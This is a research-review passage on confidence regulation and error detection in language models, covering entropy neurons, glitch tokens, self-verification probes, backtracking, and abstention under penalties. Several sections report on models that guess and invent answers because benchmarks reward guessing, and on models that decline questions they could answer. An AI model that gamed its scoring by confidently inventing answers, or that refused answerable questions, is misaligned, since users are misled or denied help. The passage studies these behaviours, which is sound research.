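A model can also respond to uncertainty by spreading its probabilities more evenly instead of declining to answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons, which do this in the final layer. These neurons have large output weights but hardly affect any logit directly, because they write to directions that the final weights map to nearly zero. They act through the normalisation step just before the logits, which divides the activations by their overall size.

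Suppose the final activations are 4, 3 and 0. The first two each determine the logit of one token, and the third has no direct effect on any logit. Normalisation divides all three by their overall size, √(4² + 3² + 0²) = 5, which gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0. With output weights of 10, the logits are 8 and 6, and the first token has a probability of 88%.

If an entropy neuron writes 12 to the third position, the size becomes √(4² + 3² + 12²) = 13. The logits fall to about 3.1 and 2.3, and the probability of the first token falls to 68%, though it is still the top choice. The effect is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 2.6, except that the network sets the temperature separately for each token.

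Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and several other models. They also found token-frequency neurons, which move the output distribution towards or away from the frequency of each token in the training text. That frequency distribution is the best guess a language model can make without using its input, so these neurons can produce the kind of drift that Kang and colleagues observed in other networks.

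To see when entropy neurons become active, the researchers gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of text followed by an exact copy. Models become very confident in the second half because they can predict each token by copying. One entropy neuron became more active there and kept the probabilities from becoming too extreme. When the researchers held the neuron at its average level from the first half, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. Disabling the attention heads that detect the repetition made the neuron less active.

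Such hedging can reduce a model's average log loss. Lowering the probability of a correct token from 99.9% to 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss. If the top choice is wrong, the same change might raise the probability of the correct token from 0.01% to 1%, which reduces the loss by 4.6. The hedge therefore lowers the average loss if the model is wrong more than about once in 45 such cases.

The entropy neuron counts as an internal mechanism for regulating confidence, since weakening it makes the model more confident. But in this experiment it responded to repetition, where the model risks overconfidence, rather than to a particular mistake. It lowers confidence in both right and wrong predictions.

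### Barely trained tokens

Inputs that a model has hardly ever seen are a good test of any detector. Such inputs are easy to find for language models because engineers usually build the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, from a separate, smaller collection of text. A string that is common in that collection gets its own token even if it almost never occurs in the model's training text, so training barely adjusts the numbers that represent it.

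The best-known example is the token " SolidGoldMagikarp", which begins with a space. Rumbelow and Watkins described it and similar tokens in early 2023. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, they write that they noticed these tokens because their numerical representations lay closest to the average of the whole vocabulary. Many of the tokens made GPT-3 give different replies to the same prompt, even at a setting that should always give the same reply. According to posts collected in *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), ChatGPT reliably answered "distribute" when a user asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp".

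Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a systematic search for undertrained tokens. They picked out the 2% of tokens whose weights looked least trained, then prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1%. They confirmed 200 tokens in GPT-J, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", and 556 in Llama 3 8B. In most models, confirmed tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

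The problem persisted in later models. In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, Willison (2025) describes a test in which the token " Nameeee" led to replies about emoji or a mathematical expression. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that leaves the model's weights unchanged.

A model may fail to repeat a token even if it has detected that the token is strange. Training pushes the token's logit down, as it did with the "unfamiliar" output in the toy detector, which makes the token hard to produce. But the model could still have replied that it did not recognise the string, and in these cases it treated the string as an ordinary word.

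The activations may still reveal glitch tokens. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), summarising earlier work on a detector called GlitchProber, reports that these tokens produce markedly unusual attention patterns and activity in the middle layers.

The default-refusal circuit may explain the failure, though it has been traced only in a different model and for ordinary names. An invented name such as "Michael Batkin" consists of well-trained tokens that the model has learned to recognise as a personal name. A barely trained token may not activate the features for names or any others that lead to a refusal. The circuit handles unfamiliar subjects in familiar language, and there is little reason to expect it to recognise every kind of strange input.

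### What training contributes

The ability to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names seems to arise mostly in base models, before any training as an assistant. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma, and the same features affected refusals in the chat version. In Brzezinka's study, further training on Polish text made a probe's scores follow the popularity of Polish names more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.10 to 0.28 for one model.

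The same seems to be true of some signals that predict made-up answers. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified a small set of neurons that predict such answers in chat models and were already predictive in the base models. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) later confirmed that such neurons predict made-up answers and that suppressing them affects accuracy. However, the selected neurons were samples from larger groups with similar activity, and none was common to all three sets of questions.

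Ordinary text may train a model to detect unfamiliar subjects, even though the argument about missing training signals says that nothing rewards such detection. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a confident prediction of "basketball" gives a low loss. After an obscure name, an equally confident prediction would usually give a high loss, and spreading the probability over many sports would give a lower one. A model that distinguishes the two cases will therefore have a lower loss overall, even though no example is labelled "unfamiliar". This explanation is plausible, but these experiments did not test it directly.

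Language models learn to decline questions mainly in the training that comes after pretraining. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes a common method in which engineers ask a model many questions, mark which ones it answers correctly, and train it to decline the others. A model trained this way can decline too often or still invent answers.

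*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals of harmful requests share an internal commitment to decline, and that the two types separate sharply only in the final layers. Training may therefore connect several existing signals, including unfamiliarity, to the same refusal response.

Later training can also weaken that connection. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested a Llama 3.1 model after successive training stages and found that rewarding verifiably correct answers made it worse at abstaining. If declining earns no more reward than a wrong answer, guessing can only increase the model's expected reward. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found the opposite problem, that models decline questions they could answer because the prompt gives them the option,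 and attributes this mainly to training on example replies.

Teaching a model new facts can damage the familiarity signal too. *SEAT* (2025) reports that a model's activations clearly separated facts it knew from facts about fictional subjects. After ordinary training on one set of fictional facts, the activations no longer separated known facts from a second fictional set the model had never learned, and the model confidently answered questions it would previously have declined.

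## How language models detect a wrong answer they have already given

The default-refusal circuit works before a language model answers. If the model still answers wrongly, detecting the error means rejecting an answer that the same weights just produced.

### Why the winning probability can't expose an error

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" a probability of 60% and "Canberra" 40%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the model answers "Sydney". Any check based only on those two probabilities will also favour "Sydney", because it was chosen for having the higher probability.

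With more than two options, even the top probability can be low. If "Sydney" had 20% and 80 other cities had 1% each, "Sydney" would probably be wrong, but no other city would be a better answer. The probabilities a model uses to choose an answer can therefore show that the answer is doubtful, but not that a different one is better.

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) analyses the same problem in people, who often realise they have made a mistake without being told. In its model, a person judges whether something is moving left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). Their evidence, X_act, is drawn from a normal distribution centred on d, and they answer "right" if X_act is above zero. The paper compares three ways of computing the person's confidence in that answer. The examples in the table use a standard deviation of 1, so evidence X gives "right" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2X)).

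| Model | Evidence behind the confidence | Example | Confidence in "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | X_act, the evidence that decided the answer | X_act = 0.5 | 73% |
| Post-decisional | X_act plus later evidence, X_new | X_act = 0.5, X_new = −1.5 | 12% |
| Second-order | Partly separate evidence, X_conf, plus the answer itself | X_conf = −1.5 | 21% |

First-order confidence can't fall below 50%, because the person answers "right" only when X_act is above zero. Post-decisional and second-order confidence can fall below 50%, so both allow the person to detect an error. The second-order example assumes that the noise in X_conf is independent of the noise in X_act. Based on X_conf alone, the probability of "right" would be only 5%. But a person with this much noise answers correctly 84% of the time, so the answer itself is evidence for "right" and raises the probability to 21%.

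In a language model, the first-order signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. A second-order signal would come from a later, partly separate evaluation of the finished answer. A group at Google DeepMind has studied both. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave models simple visual choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast, and measured a first-order signal, the gap between the logits of the two answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this gap predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.864 for the difference in contrast itself. The gap also separated right from wrong answers among images of equal difficulty.

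As the images became easier, the gap grew when the model was right and shrank when it was wrong. The researchers treat this as a sign that the logits reflect the strength of the model's evidence. The pattern doesn't show whether the model also has a second-order signal, because Fleming and Daw found it in all three of their models.

### Answering, checking and correcting

To look for a second-order signal, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, gave Gemma 3 27B 7,227 general-knowledge questions from a standard set called TriviaQA. They used greedy decoding throughout and put each question through three stages:

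1. The model gave a short answer without any reasoning and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. In a new prompt, it saw the question and its own answer, and replied Y or N to whether the answer was correct.
3. It then saw this verdict as well, and gave what it believed to be the correct answer.

The model approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It therefore caught just under a third of its errors and rarely rejected a correct answer. The researchers summarise this with a measure of sensitivity:

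d′ = z(share of right answers approved) − z(share of wrong answers approved)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. Gemma's sensitivity was 1.67, whereas a model that approved right and wrong answers equally often would have a sensitivity of 0.

The model had particular trouble detecting its own errors. On a subset of 1,929 questions, the researchers also asked it to check wrong answers written by another model. It approved 59% of its own wrong answers, compared with 31% of the other model's plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those from an unrelated subject. This would be expected if the model often checks an answer using the same mistaken association that produced it.

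The researchers then compared the wrong answers the model caught with those it missed. If the model relied on a first-order signal, it should mostly have caught the answers with low token probabilities. But token probability predicted detection at close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.48 in the main analysis and 0.53 in a supplementary one. The confidence the model had stated earlier was a better predictor, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.70.

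This result counts against a purely first-order explanation. It also fits poorly with the post-decisional model, in which the original evidence still contributes to later confidence, so it should help predict which errors the language model catches. The result fits better with a partly separate evaluation, which Kumaran and colleagues compare to recognition in human memory. Someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may still recognise that "Sydney" is wrong.

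Across all the questions, the separate evaluation was not more accurate. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for token probability.

### A signal at the line break

In the checking prompt, a line break follows the answer as a separate token. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the line break can depend on the question and the answer but not on the later request to check the answer. If those activations contain an evaluation of the answer, the model computed it independently of the request.

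Kumaran and colleagues trained a linear probe on these activations to predict whether the model would later approve the answer. At layer 30 of 62, its AUROC was 0.99 for all answers. For wrong answers alone, it was 0.96 in the paper's tables but 0.89 in a figure caption. The best combination of token probability and stated confidence reached only 0.72 on the wrong answers. A classifier using only the wording and length of the question and answer reached 0.56 on all answers, so the probe was not relying on surface features alone.

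To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers ran a patching experiment on 1,000 questions. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, so the model no longer had access to the answer it was checking. They then restored the original activations one token and layer at a time.

| Condition | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 1.17 |
| Answer replaced by an average | 0.09 |
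| Last token of the answer restored, layer 15 | 1.23 |
| Line break restored, layer 30 | 0.89 |
| Last token of the prompt restored, layer 35 | 1.25 |
| Token after the line break restored, any layer | No recovery |

Restoring the line break alone recovered about 74% of the lost sensitivity, while restoring the token after it recovered none. A probe could predict the verdict from that later token too, but the model doesn't seem to use the information there.

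When the researchers removed the information at the line break by replacing its activations with an average, sensitivity changed by no more than about 0.06. Doing the same to the last token of the answer at layer 22 reduced sensitivity to −0.21. At layer 27, replacing the answer token's activations left sensitivity at 0.82, and replacing both tokens' activations left it at 0.31. The two tokens seem to carry overlapping information, so either can partly make up for the loss of the other, as in the self-repair experiments. The researchers also changed only one layer at a time, which may have let the information through at other layers.

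The patching result might instead mean that the restored activations supplied the answer and later layers then evaluated it afresh. An earlier experiment makes this less likely, at least for stated confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, took the line-break activations from a question on which the model had stated low confidence and inserted them into one on which it had stated high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it, and swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

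The same study traced how confidence moves through the model. Information from the answer moves to the line break in layers 22 to 28, then to the token just before the confidence rating in layers 30 to 36. Blocking this second step changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% when the researchers blocked attention to an unrelated token. Blocking the rating's direct attention to the question and answer had no more effect than that control. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored evaluation instead of making a new one when asked for a rating.

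Changing the activations from which the model produced its answer did not affect its stated confidence. Six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38% in one analysis and about 75% in another. The researchers found that the line break played a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length.

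The signal comes close to meeting the earlier definition of an internal mechanism for recognising errors, because changing it changes the model's verdict. But it tracks the verdict much more closely than the answer's correctness. In the Gemma experiment, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and at 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a similar difference in Gemma 4 31B. Activations just after the answer predicted whether the model would later stand by it with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether it was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66.

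### Sums that a model computes but doesn't check

A model can also approve a wrong answer that it has enough information to reject. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters to judge short solutions to word problems. A correct solution might read "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The researchers changed one or both of the 13s to another number, such as 16.

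When only one number was wrong, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged about 60% of cases correctly, and a version trained on mathematics judged about 99% correctly. When both numbers were wrong in the same way, Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 12%, and the other models also had great difficulty, even though all four could calculate the sums perfectly.

The researchers traced the failure to what they call consistency heads, attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond when the digits of the stated sum match those of the final answer. In "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", the digits match, so the model accepts the solution. To confirm this, the researchers copied the activations of six such heads from a prompt whose numbers disagreed into a prompt with matching errors, which was enough to change the model's verdict.

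Probes could read the correct sum only from the upper layers, after the model had already compared the digits. Here the fixed order of the layers does obstruct a check. When a transformer processes a token, a middle layer can use what earlier tokens produced up to that depth, but not what they produced in higher layers. The researchers took the activations from layer 22, which contained the sum, and added them to layer 1 at the next token. Accuracy on the matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points. Writing out the correct sum as text should also help, because the next pass would receive it at the first layer.

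The researchers planted these errors themselves, and the problems involved only one-digit numbers. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, instead studied errors that a model made on its own. They gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions such as 327 + 471 and recorded the activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. One kind of probe predicted the first digit the model would write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct answer. In the last few layers, the best probes of both kinds were right about 90% of the time or more, even though the model got half of the sums wrong.

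When the two probes disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Most of the error detectors built in this way, or trained directly on right and wrong answers, were more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes might have learned to do the addition themselves, so the researchers also tested an early layer. The digits of both numbers were easy to read there, but probes could not predict the sum. The later activations must therefore contain something the model has worked out, which the researchers think is partial and noisy information about the right answer.

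The detectors also worked on word problems that the model solved in written steps, judging about 85% of the steps correctly without further training. The best detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones, and the researchers had the model redo each flagged step after a message such as "That step looks suspicious." With the most effective messages, the model fixed 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. Even reliable error detection is therefore of limited use if the model repeats the same faulty calculation.

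### Correction without outside feedback

Asking a model to reconsider can make it less accurate. Suppose it has answered 75 of 100 questions correctly. If it fixes 20% of its errors but abandons 10% of its right answers, it gains 5 correct answers and loses 7.5. The outcome depends on how well it distinguishes errors from right answers, and on how often its new answers are correct.

Early results were discouraging. According to Kumaran and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models could not correct their reasoning errors unaided and sometimes did worse after trying. Sun and colleagues add that the same study found earlier correction methods had succeeded partly because the correction process used the right answers, which a model in ordinary use does not have.

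Later models have done better on factual questions. Gemma 3 27B raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2% in the three-stage experiment, and Qwen 2.5 7B went from 58.5% to 63.2% on 3,500 questions. Qwen caught half of its errors and approved 95% of its right answers. Both are older open models, so current systems may achieve larger gains.

The gains may not come entirely from detecting errors. The first prompt forbade reasoning, but the second answers often included some, and this extra text may have helped the model find the right answer. Gemma also changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just approved, which made up 328 of the 856 wrong answers it changed. After rejecting an answer, it changed it 97% of the time.

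Gemma corrected about a third of the wrong answers it revised, whether it had approved or rejected them. Neither stated confidence nor the strength of the verdict predicted which revisions would succeed. The probe at the line break predicted this weakly, with an AUROC of 0.61 (0.68 for Qwen). On a task in which Gemma chose among three labels for a pair of sentences, the AUROC rose to 0.86, perhaps because only two labels remained once it had rejected the first. The line-break activations therefore contain some information about whether the model can fix an error, but on open questions they predict this much less well than they predict whether the model will reject the answer.

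### Backtracking in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before answering. They often backtrack, abandoning a line of reasoning or a proposed answer and trying another, typically after a word such as "Wait". Earlier work attributes a substantial part of these models' advantage over base models to backtracking, according to *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

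Ward and colleagues looked for the internal trigger in a reasoning model built from Llama 3.1 8B:

1. They collected 300 of its reasoning texts and marked the places where it backtracked.
2. They averaged the activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each of these places, and subtracted the average for the texts as a whole. This gave a direction associated with backtracking.
3. They ran the original base model on the same texts and calculated a direction from its activations in the same way.
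4. They added each direction to the activations of both models at layer 10 and counted words such as "wait" and "hmm".

The two directions were similar, and both made the reasoning model backtrack far more often. Neither had this effect on the base model. Reasoning training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour, much as later training seems to connect unfamiliar names to refusals.

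It is unclear what the signal represents. The direction taken from the base model does not directly raise the logit of "wait". It is active in much of the text, often where the model does not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is absent. Even random noise made backtracking somewhat more common. Ward and colleagues conclude that they have found one part of what triggers backtracking in one model, and that the rest is unknown.

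Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have learned to act on the same kind of evaluation that the team found after short answers. They did not test this, but Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They extracted a direction that represents a model's confidence and steered the model along it just after it proposed an answer. This changed both its stated confidence and the probability that its next token would begin a backtrack. The confidence direction was about as effective as one taken directly from examples of backtracking.

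A model may backtrack without having found an error. In three models with 32 billion parameters, Cheng and colleagues found that about 87% of reasoning texts contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times on average. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that before the probability of the answer jumps, "wait" tends to introduce a change or extension of the reasoning. After the jump, it usually introduces a double-check of a solution the model has already reached.

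Frequent backtracking can also be a sign that the model is stuck. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The unsuccessful attempts contained more revisions and more late bursts of backtracking than the successful ones. Something in these models may be responding to the difficulty, but this often does not lead to a solution.

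Models can also change their answers without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through repeated internal steps instead of written text. In 32% of cases, the leading answer held for at least three steps before a different one replaced it and became the final answer. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the others. The abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question 72% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The new answer was correct in 52% of the reversals. This suggests that the later steps often reject a superficial match, although the reversals may not have caused the higher accuracy.

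## Whether the error signal reaches what a model says and does

Users of a language model see its answers but not its activations, so an internal sign of error helps them only if it affects those answers or the model's statements about their reliability.

### What a probe detects and the model's own check misses

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of detecting errors in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers let each model answer freely, then located the tokens that decide whether the answer is right, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Earlier probes had often read the last token of the whole response. For a Mistral model answering trivia questions, probing the answer itself instead raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

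The table compares this probe with two methods that need no training: P(True) (the model's own rating of its answer) and the lowest token score within the answer.

| Model and questions | P(True) | Lowest token score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trivia | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, pronouns | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3, trivia | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
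| Llama 3, mathematics | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on marked answers to the same kind of question. When Orgad and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, it rarely did better than the token scores. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that models have several task-specific signals of truth instead of a universal one.

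Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. This hardly helped on questions that the model usually answered correctly, but accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some other groups, including questions that the model usually got wrong and only occasionally got right. The activations therefore contained information that distinguished the right answer from a wrong one that the model produced more often. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training to predict likely text may override this information. Alternatively, the information may arrive too late to affect the answer, since the probe reads each answer only after the model has written it.

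### Changing an answer under advice

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's confidence affects its behaviour in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B questions with two options, such as whether a town's latitude is 16.8 or 25.3, and calculated its confidence from the logits. A second prompt then gave Gemma an answer supposedly from another model, along with that model's accuracy. The researchers invented this advice, so they could choose whether it agreed with Gemma's answer. In half of the conditions, they hid Gemma's original answer from it.

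When the original answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, Gemma's behaviour changed abruptly at a confidence threshold. It nearly always switched answers below the threshold and mostly kept its choice above it. The threshold was 0.77 when the adviser was 50% accurate, 0.92 at 60% and 0.96 at 70%.

An ideal reasoner would switch much less readily. If p is the confidence in the original answer and q is the adviser's accuracy, the probability that the original answer is right after a disagreement is

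p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q)

This is below one half exactly when p is less than q. The three thresholds should therefore have been 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. With two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should never change anyone's mind. On average, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as the formula warrants, while supportive advice moved it about as far as the formula warrants.

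Showing Gemma its original answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points and reduced how often contrary advice changed its choice, from 85% of cases to 39%. Kumaran and colleagues found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were also more likely to keep an answer when it was shown to them.

These results show that confidence predicts whether a model changes its answer, but they do not show that a separate component uses that confidence. The confidence here is a first-order signal, and a wide gap between two logits is naturally harder to reverse than a narrow one. The researchers changed the advice and the visible text, not the confidence itself.

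### Declining to answer

A later study added the intervention that earlier work lacked. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it answered 63.7% correctly. When they added a fifth option to abstain, the model chose it 56.6% of the time. It was more likely to abstain when its first-round confidence had been low, and was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on this choice as the question's difficulty or subject matter.

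Abstention removed more right answers than wrong ones. The share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly fell by 34 percentage points, to 30.0%, while the share it answered incorrectly fell by 23 points, to 13.4%. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 64% to 69%.

The intervention used Gemma 3 27B, whose activations are open to researchers:

1. They selected 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and 25 on which it preferred an answer only slightly. It had answered all 50 correctly.
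2. They averaged the activations at the end of the prompt for each group and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction for high confidence.
3. They pushed the activations along this direction, or against it, while the model processed 500 new questions.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The added vector was at most 6% of the normal size of the activations. The steering that Che and Li criticised in the experiments on unknown names was about twice the normal size, so this result is much better evidence about how the model ordinarily works.

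The direction's meaning is less certain. It may partly encode the abstention option itself, because the researchers chose the two groups by how much the model preferred answering to abstaining. The direction also affected the number of answers far more than their accuracy. Between the two extremes, the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy on those questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

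To examine what stated confidence measures, Kumaran later had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then decide in a separate prompt whether to give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Across eight combinations of model and question set, ratings in words predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with a median difference of 0.13 in AUROC. For token probabilities, the median difference was 0.02.

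This difference could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is low, its confidence will closely match its decisions, but even a good estimate of correctness will sometimes be wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain, but it predicted correctness at close to chance level. Stated confidence thus seems to include a readiness to stand by an answer that has little to do with whether the answer is right. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

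### Models that ignore the penalty for errors

An answer with an 80% chance of being right may be good enough for a quiz but not for a medical dose. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models take such differences into account. Their prompts gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If c is the probability of being right, answering earns c − (1 − c)λ points on average. This is at least 0 when

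c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

A model should therefore answer only if it is at least 50% confident when the penalty is 1, 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100.

The researchers tested ten models, including Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, the models almost never abstained, even with a penalty of 100. Their stated confidence also hardly changed with the penalty. For penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, and its decisions matched the rule in only 26% of cases. Explicitly telling models to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference.

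Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and the other models' scores improved too. The researchers conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. The improvement is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because all ten models still scored below 0, the score for declining every question. Most of the gain probably came from answering fewer questions, regardless of which ones the rule selected.

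These results seem to conflict with the finding that confidence drives abstention, but the prompts differed greatly. Kumaran and colleagues urged caution and falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option. Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the models to work out what it implied. Wording had a large effect even within the Gemma experiments. When the researchers told Gemma to abstain below a stated level of confidence, it abstained on under 5% of questions until that level reached 80%. They then tried 20 rewordings and used one that worked. They also excluded a Llama model that abstained on only 4% of questions despite the cautious prompt.

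Both findings can be true if internal confidence affects which questions a model is most likely to decline, while training and the prompt set how low that confidence must be before the model declines. If a model answers almost everything, differences in its confidence can rarely affect whether it answers. The models that Wang and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond better to penalties.

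### Why guessing pays

Standard tests give a model little reason to use signs of error. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it will get about 70 right and 30 wrong. If it abstains on the 40 it does not know, it will get 60 right and none wrong.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
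|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

When a test doesn't penalise wrong answers, guessing scores better on average than saying "I don't know", however small the chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this helps explain why models keep inventing answers, since developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and which models to release. An earlier version of the argument, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

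The incentive can affect how models rank. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also removed some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

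They propose stating the scoring rule in every question. For example, the instructions could state that abstaining earns 75% of a point and a wrong answer earns nothing, so a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If wrong answers carried no penalty, the instructions would ask for a best guess. With the rules stated, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini because it no longer lost points by abstaining when guessing carried no penalty.

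Scoring is only part of the explanation. GPT-5-mini abstained often even though accuracy scores discourage abstaining, so developers do not always follow the incentive. Wang and colleagues' results also show that stating a penalty does not by itself make a model cautious. A test with stated penalties would lower the scores of such models, but developers would still have to train them differently. Penalties also cannot make a model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

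Some errors also arise before anyone scores the model. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will generate false statements even if all its training data are true. Their proof turns the model into a checker, which accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They consider how often this checker would be wrong on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. The share of errors in what the model generates is at least

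2 × (checker's error rate) − (number of valid statements / number of errors) − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration that should be small after pretraining. If the checker is wrong 10% of the time and the other two terms are negligible, at least 20% of the model's output will be false.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, neither the model nor any checker built from it can identify the right date. This does not prevent the model from recognising that it doesn't know the date. OpenAI notes in its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that invented answers are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

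### Reports about internal states

The experiments with swapped activations showed that a model's stated confidence can draw on an internal evaluation. Agolli describes a broader test by Lindsey (2025), who inserted the activation pattern of a known concept into a model and asked it about its internal state. The prompt gave no hint of the concept, so a correct report had to depend on the activations. The most capable models succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions, and Lindsey concluded that failures of introspection "remain the norm".

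This test used inserted concepts rather than errors, so the 20% is not an estimate of how often models notice their mistakes. But the test does show that a pattern can be present in the activations and strong enough for researchers to control without appearing reliably in the model's reports. Training may improve such reports. Agolli cites work by Binder and colleagues (2025) in which models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same behaviour, though only on simple tasks.

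### Whether self-assessment should overrule a conclusion

Agolli argues that an AI agent can become worse at separating sound reasoning from faulty reasoning if it withdraws every conclusion that it judges unjustified, a safeguard Agolli calls the veto. This can happen if the process that keeps or drops conclusions uses an internal signal that the self-assessment cannot access.

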